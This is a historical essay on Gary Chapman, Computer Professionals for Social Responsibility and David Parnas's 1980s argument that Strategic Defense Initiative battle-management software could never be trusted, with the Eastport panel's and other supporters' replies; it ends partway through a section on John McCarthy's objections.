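# Gary Chapman's arguments on the reliability of SDI battle-management software

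## The missile shield, its software and CPSR's campaign

Gary Chapman (1952–2010) was the first executive director of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), an American association that campaigned in the 1980s against the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI, or "Star Wars"), the US programme to defend the country against nuclear missiles. CPSR's main objection was that the defence would depend on a very large computer program that had to work the first time it was needed. CPSR held that nobody could make such a program trustworthy, meaning that people would have good reason to rely on it before it was used. Several people made this argument, most famously David Parnas in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, eight short essays he submitted when he resigned from a Pentagon advisory panel in June 1985. Chapman, a political scientist by training, did more to organise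 and publish the technical case than to devise it.

### What SDI asked of its computers

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to find a way to destroy nuclear missiles and their warheads in flight. The policy he had inherited deterred a Soviet attack by threatening to kill millions of Soviet civilians in return. According to the Reagan Library (2025), he wanted to replace that threat with a shield. A new Pentagon office, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), ran the programme.

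That summer a group of specialists, the Defense Technology Study Team, drew up a five-year, $25 billion research plan as the basis for deciding whether to deploy a defence. The leader of its panel on directed-energy weapons gives these figures in the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. People usually called the exercise the Fletcher study, after its chairman, James Fletcher. One volume of its report dealt with battle management, the computing that tracks targets, tells warheads from decoys, assigns weapons and checks results during an attack. The team warned that designers had to develop this software together with the rest of the defence and could not add it afterwards.

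The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a public report Congress commissioned from its own technical advisers, describes the task in detail. It works through an imaginary battle, using a design of the kind SDIO might have deployed after 2000. A missile's flight has four phases, and each sets its own time limit.

| Phase | Duration | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Boost | Tens to hundreds of seconds | Rocket engines lift the missile |
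| Post-boost | Tens of seconds to tens of minutes | A guided upper stage releases warheads and decoys |
| Mid-course | About 20 minutes, less for missiles from submarines | Warheads and decoys coast through space |
| Re-entry | 30 to 60 seconds | Warheads fall through the atmosphere to their targets |

The battle would start when infrared telescopes on high satellites picked up the hot exhaust of rising rockets. Computers would separate the moving plumes from the ground and clouds behind them, work out how many missiles of each type had left each site, and open a "track file" on each missile, a running history of its motion. Other satellites would then join the tracking, and because two of them might see the same rocket, the computers would have to compare their observations and give each object a single identification number. Next they would match orbiting interceptors with missiles within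 their reach, send each interceptor a flight plan, launch it and correct its course on the way. Finally, they would judge whether each interceptor had hit and remove destroyed missiles from the list of targets.

According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the first interceptors would have to leave "a few minutes at most" after a launch was first detected. People could put the system on alert in advance, and the designs under study let them authorise the release of weapons, but they could do little else once the shooting started. Under one hypothetical rule, three launches within a minute would ready the computers, which would order interceptors to fire when they detected a fourth.

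A missile that got through the boost phase would release its upper stage, called a post-boost vehicle, which manoeuvres in space and drops warheads one at a time on separate courses, with decoys among them. To hit this vehicle before it had released all its warheads, the defence would probably have to fire while the original rocket was still burning, and aim at a place the vehicle had not yet reached. An interceptor that travels at 8 kilometres a second needs 250 seconds to cover 2,000 kilometres, and a warhead moves 1,750 kilometres in that time. A laser would also have to aim ahead of its target. Its beam takes only milliseconds to arrive, but the computers might need five to ten seconds to process the observation and give the order, and a warhead can travel up to 70 kilometres while they do it.

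In mid-course the main difficulty was telling warheads from decoys. The attacker could send hundreds of thousands of decoys, many of which might look just like warheads to the available sensors. As objects passed out of one satellite's view, the computers had to match the old tracks with observations from the next satellite, then direct ground-based rockets at the objects they classified as warheads. Telling them apart was somewhat easier in the last phase, because air slows light decoys before it slows warheads. Ground radars and aircraft with infrared sensors would take over the tracking and guide a final set of interceptors, with a minute or less to do it.

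These phases would overlap because missiles launched at different times would be at different stages of flight. The defence would have to fight several kinds of battle at once, while protecting its own satellites from attack and reorganising itself around whatever it had lost. The layers would not fail independently either. If the defence performed poorly against rising rockets, so many warheads and decoys could get through that they overwhelmed the later layers, even if those layers worked well in themselves. The Office of Technology Assessment called the software "the glue bonding the components together into a fighting system".

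The Fletcher study estimated that the program would need between 6 and 10 million lines of code, each roughly one written instruction. On 19 April 1985 the journal *Science* reported that SDI might need "as many as 100 million lines of error-free software code". *Star Wars*, a book chapter on the professional responsibility of computer scientists, reproduces the passage. Both figures were guesses about a program that nobody had designed. In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment still had no specific plan for the defence to examine, which partly explains why the estimates differed by a factor of ten or more. Neither is very reliable, and critics of the software needed arguments beyond its size.

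### CPSR and its choice of argument

CPSR is slightly older than SDI. Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, trace it to a mailing list at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, a laboratory where computer scientists could avoid the pressure to seek military grants. In 1981 Severo Ornstein and other researchers there began to discuss what their profession could do about the danger of nuclear war. Early in his career, Ornstein had worked on SAGE, a computerised air-defence system. Researchers from Stanford and elsewhere joined the discussion. The group chose its name at a meeting in Palo Alto in the summer of 1982 and registered as a non-profit organisation early the next year.

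CPSR's first concern was accidental war. In an early public statement, written for an advertisement in the *San Jose Mercury News*, it warned that computer failure or human error might set off a nuclear exchange. CPSR therefore already had a position on computers in nuclear weapons when Reagan announced SDI, which gave it a much larger target for criticism. The Pentagon launched another the same year, the Strategic Computing Initiative, a separate artificial intelligence programme whose first projects included an autonomous vehicle and an assistant for pilots. Ornstein, Lucy Suchman and Brian Cantwell Smith, CPSR's first president, criticised it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984. They argued that an artificial intelligence, like any computer system, may behave wrongly in a situation its designers did not foresee, so nobody should use one for decisions that could end in catastrophe.

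Members disagreed about whether to call the militarisation of computing wrong or to argue that particular military systems would not work. Suchman often led discussions of this question, and Smith pressed for the technical argument. Several considerations favoured it. Physicians for Social Responsibility, the doctors' group on which CPSR modelled itself, had shown that professionals could oppose nuclear war by speaking about what they knew. CPSR's guidelines limited it to education and barred it from lobbying for specific legislation. A technical argument also let people with different politics belong to the same organisation. It was more credible than ordinary protest because computer scientists were casting doubt on their own technology, in a field funded largely by the military. Some of them lost professional opportunities as a result, and a major computing conference refused CPSR a booth.

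Finn and DuPont describe the outcome as a moral argument built on technical expertise, which seems right. Relying on expertise carried a risk, because much of CPSR's case depended on an engineering claim that other engineers could dispute. Someone who opposes a weapon as immoral does not need to know whether it works.

### Chapman as director

Chapman, whom CPSR hired to run this campaign, had been a medic in the Army Special Forces, the Green Berets, in the mid-1970s, and took a degree in political science at Occidental College in 1979. He was a doctoral student in political science at Stanford when he left for CPSR in 1984, according to his *New York Times* obituary, *Gary Chapman, Internet Ethicist, Dies at 58* (2010). Ornstein recalled in the obituary that hiring a former Green Beret briefly raised eyebrows among peace activists. Chapman took office on 1 January 1985. *Remembering Gary*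 (2011), a memoir by Latella, an Italian computer scientist who worked with him, reproduces the newsletter's notice of the appointment, which gave his research interests as political philosophy, artificial intelligence and the military uses of AI.

He stayed for about six years according to Finn and DuPont, or seven according to the obituary. He was not a computer scientist. Marc Rotenberg, a longtime colleague, said that Chapman "helped many distinguished computer scientists articulate their concerns", and most of his work on SDI fits that description. He organised the group's work, found and edited other people's writing, and spoke for CPSR to the press.

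He also wrote, chiefly for *The CPSR Newsletter*. Latella lists "The Politics of the Strategic Defense Initiative", from summer 1986, and a spring 1988 piece with C. Johnson on arms control, the US plan for nuclear war and the National Test Bed, SDIO's planned network of computers for simulating attacks. Chapman also commented in an online forum on the dangers of computer systems. Neumann's (1986) index to the forum, in *RISKS-1.46*, lists his comments from December 1985 on the Eastport group, the panel that Parnas had left, and from January 1986 on the physicist Freeman Dyson.

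Chapman's most quotable remarks about battle management concern AirLand Battle, the Army's doctrine for fighting on the ground with the help of computerised intelligence and weapons. In a two-part article of 1985–86, he called the term "battle management" an oxymoron. He wrote that artificial intelligence researchers had built successful systems only where the variables stayed within a range they understood well, and that battle was nothing like that. In a passage that Latella quotes, he concluded that automating "our ignorance of how to cope with war" would only make the disaster worse. Chapman thought people did not understand war well enough to hand it over to a machine. The article shows what a former soldier could bring to a debate that was mostly about programming, though it is not a verdict on SDI's software.

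### The campaign

CPSR campaigned publicly with a slide and audio show on the risks of computers in war. Steve Berlin of the Boston chapter, who toured the country with it, noticed how warmly Americans felt about computers at the time; *Time* had made the personal computer its "man" of the year. Finn and DuPont think this enthusiasm made SDI easier to fund, despite estimates that a complete defence would cost between $400 billion and $800 billion. CPSR also ran a speakers' bureau, and by 1987 it had a training packet for its volunteers. Its message on SDI was that nobody could test the system properly, an unexpected form of attack might defeat it, and software that complex could not be trusted.

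The newsletter, which began in 1983, carried the argument to members and other readers. In it, Jon Jacky of the University of Washington reported on a debate about SDI computing held at MIT in the autumn of 1985. Jacky had already written "The 'Star Wars' Defense Won't Compute" for *The Atlantic* that June. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* (Jacky 2023), he says he believes it was the first article in a popular magazine to explain that software would be a serious problem for SDI. The public case against the software thus began before Parnas resigned at the end of June.

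Parnas's resignation nevertheless gave CPSR testimony it could not have produced itself, from a defence consultant who had sat on SDIO's own panel. The group advertised his papers in the newsletter and sold copies, and in 1986 he wrote an article for it. He was an ally, but he did not share all of CPSR's objections to computing in nuclear weapons research.

In 1987 Harcourt Brace Jovanovich published *Computers in Battle: Will They Work?*, which Chapman edited with David Bellin. Chapman wrote the chapter on the new generation of high-technology weapons. Berlin and Eric Roberts, who later became CPSR's president, wrote the one on SDI, and Parnas contributed "Computers in Weapons: The Limits of Confidence". Jacky (1989), in *Re: Computer enhancements of warfare*, recommended the book to an online forum on military affairs as the most comprehensive review then available, but admitted that it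 was "quite partisan" and that he had written one of its eleven chapters.

By 1988 CPSR had a study group on the National Test Bed. This was a well-chosen subject, since simulation was the obvious answer to the complaint that the defence could not be tested. CPSR's membership peaked at about this time, with 3,100 dues-paying members and 21 chapters in 1988–89. Then the Cold War eased, foundation money ran out and members gradually left. Membership was 2,100 in 1991, and when Chapman left, CPSR could not afford to replace him straight away. It dissolved in 2013, and the Public Sphere Project's *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award* announced its last prize, to Chapman, more than two years after his death.

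A separate protest, easily confused with CPSR's, drew more people. From 1985, scientists on many campuses signed pledges to refuse SDI money. In one of these, *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*, eight signatories, including the theorists Richard Karp and Manuel Blum, promised neither to seek nor to accept support from SDIO. The *Christian Science Monitor* reported in October 1986 that, according to the organisers, nearly 7,000 faculty members and graduate students had signed a merged national version. That is more than twice CPSR's membership at its height. The signers included nearly 60 per cent of the combined faculties of 20 leading physics departments. The Berkeley signatories called SDI "technically dubious and politically unwise" and warned that it would speed up the arms race and make arms control harder. Although computer scientists wrote the statement, it does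 not mention software.

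## Why the critics said the software could never be trusted

In May 1985 SDIO invited David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in British Columbia, to join its Panel on Computing in Support of Battle Management. The panel was to identify the computing problems that the United States had to solve to build a working missile defence, and SDIO paid its members $1,000 a day. Mohr (1985) counts nine members in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*; the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* gives ten. Parnas attended the first meeting, spent two weeks writing papers on the problems he saw, and resigned on 28 June.

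SDIO could not easily dismiss Parnas as an outsider. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), an interview with *Peace Magazine*, he said his military work began in 1971, when the Navy asked him to review a new computer design. He thought the design inept and spent several years helping Navy scientists defeat the project. He later led a project to rewrite the navigation and weapons software for the Navy's A-7 jet. He held a secret clearance and told SDIO he did not object to weapons development in general.

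Parnas addressed his letter to Commander James Offutt, SDIO's deputy director for battle management. Reagan had asked scientists to make nuclear weapons obsolete, and Parnas replied that they had a duty to say "we have no technological magic" for doing so. In passages that Finn and DuPont quote, he wrote that at the panel's first meeting he had seen "the dollar figures dazzling everyone", and that several speakers could not hide their delight at the technical challenges of an unreachable goal. In the last of the eight essays he enclosed, he added that no member of the panel had ever built battle-management software and that all of them stood to profit if the programme continued. These charges are about motive, and the technical argument in the other seven essays does not depend on them.

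### Why tests reveal so little about a program

Parnas began with a difference between software and the products of older kinds of engineering. Continuous mathematics describes a bridge or an amplifier well, because a small change in input produces a small change in output. If a beam holds ten tonnes and also holds twenty, an engineer can be confident that it will hold fifteen. Engineers can't make the same inference about a program, because it moves among separate states and a change in a single digit can send it down a different path. A test that succeeds for one input is therefore weak evidence about the next. A program also has far too many states for anyone to test them all. A hundred independent yes-or-no conditions are enough to allow more than a million trillion trillion combinations.

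Computer hardware has a great many states too, but manufacturers build most of it from copies of small circuits, and they can test each kind of circuit exhaustively. Programmers seldom have reason to build software from repeated copies of a small piece. Analysing a program part by part helps, but many of the surprises come from the way the parts interact. The analysis is harder still when several computers work at once, because there is no single sequence of steps to study. Parnas gave the example of a space shuttle launch that failed to start because events occurred in a combination that extensive testing had not revealed.

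People use large programs every day, but Parnas thought that these became reliable only through repeated testing and correction, before and after release. He called programming "a trial and error craft". Programmers do not expect to be right the first time, and they spend at least as long testing and correcting a program as they spent writing it. Companies release it when the rate of new errors has fallen to a level that managers will accept. Users then find more errors, learn to avoid them and wait for the next version. The armed forces work in the same way. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam the trucks that carried the computers had debugging notes on their walls.

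### Why SDI's program could not be repaired into reliability

Engineers test even a minor change to a military aircraft's software on the ground and then in flight, where they can come close to battle conditions, and errors still appear in combat. Nobody could stage a full nuclear attack to test SDI's software, and a real attack might last only half an hour, too short a time to find and correct an error.

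Parnas had several other reasons to expect serious errors. Assumptions about targets determine how weapon-aiming software recognises them, how often it takes measurements and how it filters out noise. The Soviet Union would not reveal what its warheads and decoys looked like to a sensor, and it could alter some of them on the day of the battle, so Parnas expected "subtle but fatal errors".

The defence would also have to keep working after the enemy had destroyed part of it. Engineers knew how to write software that loses some performance instead of collapsing when equipment fails. But Parnas had seen this succeed only when past experience showed which failures were likely, failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and it could miss a deadline without lasting harm. SDI would meet none of these conditions. An attacker would choose what to destroy, and could destroy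 many things at once while the computers were at their busiest.

It would also be hard to guarantee that the software finished its calculations in time. Programmers usually do this by working out the heaviest load in advance and building a schedule around it. For SDI, they would not know how many objects the computers had to track or how many computers would survive to track them. They would also have to combine the separate programs of many sensors and weapons. Most of these programs would be large, and contractors would keep changing them for years after the system entered service.

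Parnas concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". On this view, the program might work, but no one could know that it would. He told Mohr that the worst thing was that "we wouldn't trust the system if we did build it".

### The remedies he rejected

If testing and repair could not make the software trustworthy, something else might. Parnas devoted four of his essays to the candidates.

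Parnas had helped to develop many of the better methods of software engineering. In 1977 two Navy laboratories asked him to rebuild an existing aircraft program using the methods that academics recommended, which were to write down complete requirements first, divide the program into parts that hide their details from each other, and specify every part precisely. The Navy expected the work to take two to four years, but it was still going on in 1985. Parnas thought the project had shown that the methods were practical and reduced errors, but they did not eliminate errors or the need for tests. They also worked best for people who had built something similar before. His team, for instance, had found it unexpectedly hard to separate the program's mathematical model of the Earth's shape from the rest of the program, because nobody had designed such a division before. SDI's battle management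 had no earlier system to learn from. Parnas wrote that he could not build it even with all the resources he wanted, and that he did not expect 20 years of research to change this.

Parnas distinguished two uses of the term "artificial intelligence." Some researchers used it for any program that solved a problem which had previously required human intelligence. He admired some of that work but saw it only as sound engineering for particular problems. Others used the term for programs built from rules of thumb collected from human experts. He called this approach dangerous because the experts' rules turned out to be incomplete and inconsistent, and researchers patched each failure with another rule until nobody could predict what the program would do. Some of SDI's tasks also had no experts. He asked whether anyone alive could look at objects in ballistic flight and reliably tell warheads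 from decoys.

He thought automatic programming, in which a person writes a specification and a computer produces the program, was mostly a new name for an old practice. In the 1940s the phrase referred to a machine that punched the right holes in paper tape when a programmer typed a short code. Each later generation used it for the next, more convenient programming language. In any case, the computer would need a correct specification, and SDI's designers did not have the information to write one.

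The lack of a specification also undermined program verification, the mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires. The proofs Parnas had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. The Fletcher study's lowest estimate for SDI, 6 million lines, was at least 12,000 times longer. In 20 years he had seen one attempt to prove that a program would still give the right answer after equipment failed, and it rested on very unrealistic assumptions. A more serious problem than size was that a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If the specification is wrong about the enemy, a program that meets it will fail in battle. Faster computers and better mathematics would not solve this problem.

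### What Chapman and CPSR added

Few of Chapman's own statements about SDI's software are in circulation. The remarks Latella quotes, from 1985 to 1987, concern two related subjects, the Army's battlefield computers and autonomous weapons. Some of these remarks come close to Parnas's reasoning.

When General Electric researchers were reported to be developing a battle-management system to cope with "missing or contradictory information", Chapman remarked drily that a computer able to produce useful analyses from missing information would be a marvel. He noted that West Point teaches officers that "no battle plan survives contact with the enemy", and he quoted the computer scientist Alan Perlis, who said that good work in artificial intelligence automates what people already know how to do. Parnas's question about warheads and decoys raises the same problem for SDI, because people could not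 give a computer a skill that nobody had. Chapman reached this idea from military experience and the study of doctrine, without Parnas's analysis of states and tests.

In the same article, on the Army's AirLand Battle doctrine, he also argued that nobody can hold a machine responsible for killing, since it cannot feel remorse or suffer punishment. This objection would apply even to a perfectly reliable weapon, though it applies less directly to SDI, whose interceptors were meant to destroy missiles.

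CPSR's case against SDI overlapped with Parnas's on testing and complexity. The training packet it gave volunteer speakers in 1987 also called SDI "an armed early warning system" that would respond instantly to an attack. A malfunction in such a system might cause it to fire, rather than just misinform the people watching it. The description thus tied SDI to accidental war, which CPSR had feared since before SDI existed.

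### The danger of a false alarm

Warning systems had gone wrong several times. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) describes a false alarm on 3 June 1980. At 1:26 a.m., screens at the headquarters of the US bomber force showed two missiles launched from submarines, and then more. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Officers at three command posts conferred, noticed that their displays disagreed and followed no sensible pattern, and cancelled the alert after three minutes and twelve seconds. Engineers eventually traced the fault to a single chip in a communications computer. To check its lines, the computer constantly sent messages in the same form as a real warning, with a zero for the number of missiles. The failed chip replaced the zero with random digits.

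In an earlier case, on 5 October 1960, the warning system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty because a radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon. All the equipment worked, but nobody had thought of the moon when they specified what the system should do. Parnas said a proof of correctness would miss this kind of error, because the fault is in the specification.

Borning did not think the United States had come close to launching its missiles in 1980. People had time to notice that a computer was malfunctioning, and they could check its warning against separate radars. SDI would have reduced that time. The officers needed more than three minutes to dismiss the false warning, and SDI's first interceptors could hardly have waited much longer.

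The consequences of a mistake are less clear. Firing interceptors at nothing does not start a nuclear war, so a false alarm in a missile shield is less dangerous in itself than one that leads a country to launch its missiles. The risk lay mainly in the Soviet response. Borning treated the two countries' forces as a single system in which an alert on one side could prompt an alert on the other, and he expected officers to be slower to dismiss a warning in a crisis. Soviet commanders who saw American space weapons open fire during a crisis might have taken it for the start of an attack. This is plausible, but it depends on guesses about human behaviour that a computer scientist is no better qualified to make than anyone else.

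The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* proposed, as a safeguard, that the system not operate until a military commander authorised it. That would prevent most accidents in peacetime. But in a crisis the commander would have little to go on except the sensors and computers whose reliability was in doubt, and each extra minute of checking would let more missiles finish their boost phase. Designers would have to trade the risk of the system acting by mistake against the risk of it failing to stop missiles. Edward Wegman, head of mathematical sciences at the Office of Naval Research, raised both worries in a passage from *Science* that *Star Wars* reproduces, saying nobody wanted bad code to "mistakenly set off a nuclear weapon or cause something to miss a target".

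Parnas's objection that nobody could rehearse the battle has less force in the false-alarm argument, because a warning system runs every day. Peacetime operation exposes some of its errors and lets engineers correct them, as they did after 1980. The objection still holds for alarms that only a crisis would produce.

### Where Parnas and CPSR differed

Parnas wrote that his conclusions rested on "characteristics peculiar to this particular effort". Someone could accept all his conclusions and still build fighter aircraft, missiles and the software for both. He said that the military software in daily use was probably not correct, but that engineers could test it in realistic conditions and repair it. He did not discuss the politics of SDI in his essays.

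CPSR objected to a broader policy, of which SDI and the existing warning systems were both examples. In its general statement of 1982, which Finn and DuPont quote, CPSR expressed alarm at how far the nuclear threat had come to involve computers, and deplored the use of its members' skills on weapons that added more to the common danger than to security. CPSR's speakers also raised matters that Parnas had set aside. Steve Berlin of the Boston chapter complained that the administration had conceived SDI without consulting its foreign policy and arms control advisers or Congress.

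Parnas had moved closer to the peace movement by January 1987, when he spoke to *Peace Magazine*. He called nuclear weapons immoral and said that he would not work on them for any country. To his surprise, he had not lost his military contracts at once, but he no longer wanted any from the United States. SDI, he said, had "opened the eyes of even the voluntarily blind like myself". He was still not a pacifist. He would not rule out working on weapons, and he favoured more precise ones that would spare civilians. He expressed these views a year and a half after the essays, and they are not evidence that politics had shaped the essays, but they made it harder for CPSR to present him as a witness with no stake in the peace movement.

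### From untestable to untrustworthy

Nobody can test a large program completely, yet people have good reason to trust many large programs. The argument that SDI software could never be trusted because nobody could fully test it therefore needs further premises. Parnas supplied most of them, though some are better supported than others.

Chapman needed to show that no test would resemble a real attack closely enough to establish that the software could be trusted. Engineers could fire at a few of their own missiles or simulate a large attack on computers. But the people who write a simulation must guess what the enemy will do. If they make the same wrong guess as the battle-management programmers, the software will pass the test and fail in the war. An intelligent opponent also looks for conditions that the defenders did not foresee, so a long record of success in simulated battles may be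 a poor guide to how the software would perform in a real one. I find no easy way around this problem, and it seems to be the strongest of his premises.

Parnas also needed to rule out every other source of confidence in the software, both the methods he knew in 1985 and those he expected in the next 20 years. McCarthy (1985) objected in *Computing for SDI* that "no law of computer science" prevented anyone from verifying even the most complex programs. That is correct, and Parnas did not claim such a law in his essays. He did tell the Los Angeles Times that "very fundamental mathematical problems" had persuaded him, which makes his case sound more like a theorem than it is. His mathematics explains why test results do not generalise, but his conclusion that the software could never be trusted rests on his experience and judgement. Herbert Lin, an MIT researcher who shared many of his doubts,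 was more cautious. The summary of Lin's December 1985 Scientific American article, *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, says that reliable software for such a defence "may be impossible".

The argument also assumes that an undiscovered error could disable much of the defence. An error that wastes one interceptor matters little if thousands remain. Parnas had in mind a network whose computers, sensors and weapons depended heavily on one another, so the argument would be somewhat weaker against a design in which they worked independently.

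He also claimed that nobody had ever installed a large software system without extensive realistic testing. Borning's article complicates this claim. As far as the public knew, the American and Soviet command systems had never operated while both sides were on high alert, yet both governments relied on them. Governments evidently will depend on systems they have not tested in the conditions that matter most. Borning thought this was cause for considerable concern, and the fact that governments rely on such systems gives no reason to think that they are justified in doing so.

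Finally, the argument depends on how much confidence the defence requires. Parnas took his standard from Reagan's promise to make nuclear weapons obsolete, which meant the country would rely on the defence for its survival. John Shore argued in the RISKS Digest (1985) that even if SDI worked perfectly, nobody could establish that it did, so it made no sense to promise to dismantle American missiles in return for it. A defence meant only to make Soviet planners less sure of success could tolerate far more doubt about its software.

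## How supporters of SDI replied

In its first answer to Parnas, SDIO conceded part of his argument. Less than two weeks after Parnas wrote his resignation letter, Mohr interviewed Commander Offutt, who had received it. Offutt said it was "probably true" that current programming techniques would not be reliable. But he said SDI was a research programme and had asked Parnas and others to look for new methods. He was convinced that computer simulation could provide realistic tests.

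The panel Parnas had left chose to design a defence that placed fewer demands on software, rather than hope for better software.

### The Eastport panel's decentralised defence

The panel, which took the name Eastport Study Group, met for 17 days in the summer of 1985 under the computer scientist Danny Cohen. SDIO released the panel's findings early the next year. The group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that technology available "within the next several years" could produce the battle-management software, provided that SDIO chose the right architecture and designed it together with the software. Architecture here means the way the defence divides work among its sensors, weapons and computers.

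The panel saw designs from SDIO's contractors and rejected them as infeasible, because they demanded excessively sophisticated software that nobody could test adequately. The contractors had begun with sensors and weapons and treated battle management as an addition that would cost less than five per cent of the total. They had also copied the Fletcher study's idealised model, in which every part of the defence had all the information it might need.

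Its own proposal resembled an army's chain of command. Neighbouring satellites would form "battle groups" that fought largely on their own. Satellites in a group might exchange sensor readings a hundred times a second, but would send only a summary to higher command, perhaps once a second. This could work because missiles move slowly compared with radio signals. A satellite also has no immediate use for information about events beyond its reach, so coordination over long distances can be slower.

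The panel estimated from a preliminary analysis and simulations that satellites choosing their own targets independently in the boost phase would need about 20 per cent more shots than a perfectly coordinated defence to destroy the same number of missiles. The satellites would sometimes fire at the same missile and neglect another. The panel thought it better to buy more interceptors than to depend on software that was too complex to write.

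Independent battle groups appealed to supporters mainly because engineers could test one group and then estimate how the whole defence would perform. The panel observed that planners had confidence in the American missile force even though nobody had ever fired all of it. If a missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about four-fifths of such missiles to do so in a war, because one missile's failure does not generally cause another's. The same reasoning would apply to independent battle groups. This was the supporters' best answer to Parnas, because it addressed his point about testing.

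The panel also conceded a good deal to Chapman. It accepted that any program of this size would contain errors and that only a war could test the defence at full scale. It did not expect automatic programming, verification or artificial intelligence to be enough, and it foresaw no breakthrough that would let anyone write 10 million lines of code without error. It hoped instead to build a defence that worked despite its errors. Even the choice of architecture would depend partly on judgement, which the panel thought fairly accurate only when it came from people who had built something similar. It added that many of the Pentagon's biggest software contractors were "literally decades behind the state of the art".

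The panel's case was weakest for the mid-course phase, when the defence would have to project the paths of warheads and set priorities so that too many did not converge on one area. The panel thought this coordination would substantially reduce the number getting through. But it required information from a wide region, and the panel admitted that engineers could not easily test it directly and would have to rely on simulation.

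### The debates at MIT and Stanford

The two sides had already debated in public at MIT in the autumn of 1985, at an event organized by CPSR's Boston chapter. Cohen and Charles Seitz, another member of the panel, faced Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum, the author of *Computer Power and Human Reason*. *“Star Wars” Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002) describes a course for computing students built around the video of the debate.

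Parnas restated the case from his essays and said that it did not depend on the program's size. The confidence he meant was the ordinary kind people have that a car will start when they turn the key. According to Bowyer in *Video Review*, Weizenbaum said that nobody could write software for a system whose specifications were unknowable in advance. That claim is bolder and harder to defend, since programmers can work from a guess about the enemy, and the guess may be right.

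Seitz replied that engineers understood hierarchies well. A hierarchy suited both the flow of information and the physical layout of the defence, and it divided the software into parts that people could build reliably. Cohen suggested that size might become "an asset rather than a liability". He may have been thinking of his panel's view that a defence with many satellites could lose some of them and keep working.

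The audience laughed when the moderator, Michael Dertouzos, said that planners envisaged a "consistent distributed database" of missile tracks. Computers that are far apart have trouble keeping identical records up to date. The panel argued that a missile defence did not need identical records. A bank has to account for every transaction, but two battle groups can hold slightly different records of the same attack and both still shoot down missiles.

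Cohen also cited the space shuttle as a machine that depended on large, complex software. The panel similarly wrote in its report that errors had delayed shuttle launches, but that none had ever appeared in the critical code for ascent and descent. Parnas replied that NASA could postpone a launch until the last second, whereas the president could not ask the Soviet Union to delay a war.

Bowyer thinks Parnas won the debate. In his summary, which he admits is oversimplified, Parnas said "We can't test it" and Seitz answered "We can build it". That may be a fair summary of Seitz's speech, but it understates the panel's written case, which was largely about testing.

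Richard Lipton of Princeton, a panel member and former student of Parnas, took decentralisation further in a second debate, at Stanford on 19 December. Dave Caulkins, a CPSR member, described the debate in the Arms-Discussion Digest (1985), an online forum, and warned that his account might be biased. Lipton agreed with many of Parnas's criticisms of the Fletcher study's design and proposed having no battle-management system. Each satellite would carry its own sensors, weapons and computers and would treat messages from the others only as advice. A different company could program each satellite, and the defence would survive even if the KGB had written the software for one of them. Lipton compared this to the American banking system, which nobody had tested as a whole but which worked reasonably well.

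Parnas answered that a collection of satellites is still a system, whatever its designers call it. He argued that the defence would need all the information it could gather for such a difficult task, so its satellites would have to depend on one another. On banking, he described a fraudulent cheque for $38,000 that carried one bank's name and another's magnetic code. The two banks passed it back and forth until the money was long gone. Lipton correctly pointed out that the banking system had not collapsed, but a bank can recover from an occasional loss much more easily than a country can recover from a nuclear strike.

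Lipton's design would stop one satellite's error from spreading to the others, but all the satellites could still make the same error. Even if they never exchanged messages, their software might contain the same wrong description of a Soviet decoy, and tests using targets based on that description would not reveal the problem. The Eastport Study Group hoped to reduce this danger by having different teams write different versions of the software. It also wanted research into whether separate teams tend to make the same mistakes, because that would make the method less effective. Even teams that never made the same programming mistake would probably have to rely on the same American intelligence about Soviet missiles.

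### Three layers and ten warheads

Shared errors also affect the calculation for a layered defence. If the Soviet Union launched 10,000 warheads, slightly more than it had in 1985, against three layers that each stopped 90 per cent of the warheads reaching it, the first layer would let 1,000 through, the second 100 and the third 10. Together the layers would stop 99.9 per cent of the attack, although no single layer is especially good.

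At Stanford, Parnas objected that this calculation is valid only if the layers are statistically independent, meaning that a failure in one does not make failure in the others more likely. Nobody had shown that the layers were independent, and he thought they probably were not. He added that a drop in performance, especially in the first layers, could drastically increase the number of warheads that got through.

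| Assumption | Left after layer 1 | Left after layer 2 | Left after layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer stops 90% | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Layer 1 stops 50%, the others still stop 90% | 5,000 | 500 | 50 |
| A shared error cuts every layer to 50% | 5,000 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| Layer 1 stops 50% and the others run out of capacity | 5,000 | 4,100 | 4,010 |

The last row assumes that the designers sized each later layer for the number of warheads they expected to reach it. The second layer can engage only 1,000 warheads and stops 900, and the third can engage only 100 and stops 90. Both layers work as designed, but the defence fails because the first layer let through more warheads than the designers expected.

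An enemy could try to cause a shared error deliberately. The physicist Richard Garwin, who also spoke at Stanford, suggested that the Soviet Union could launch its old rockets as decoys and program its real missiles to stagger in flight, so that the two looked alike. It could put real warheads on a few of the old rockets so that the defence could not ignore them. Later in the flight, the warheads themselves could imitate decoys. Software that failed to tell decoys from real weapons would then fail in both the boost phase and mid-course. The final layer would be less vulnerable, because air slows light decoys whatever they looked like in space. The layers are therefore only partly independent, and the simple multiplication gives the best case.

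### McCarthy and the telephone network

John McCarthy, a Stanford professor, was one of the founders of artificial intelligence and had originated some of the main methods for proving programs correct. In his notes in *Computing for SDI*, he names both Parnas and CPSR as opponents. He objected that nobody knew what the software would have to do, since scientists had not yet chosen the sensors and weapons. He said the critics could therefore argue only in general terms, and that no general principle of computer science limited the size of a reliable program.

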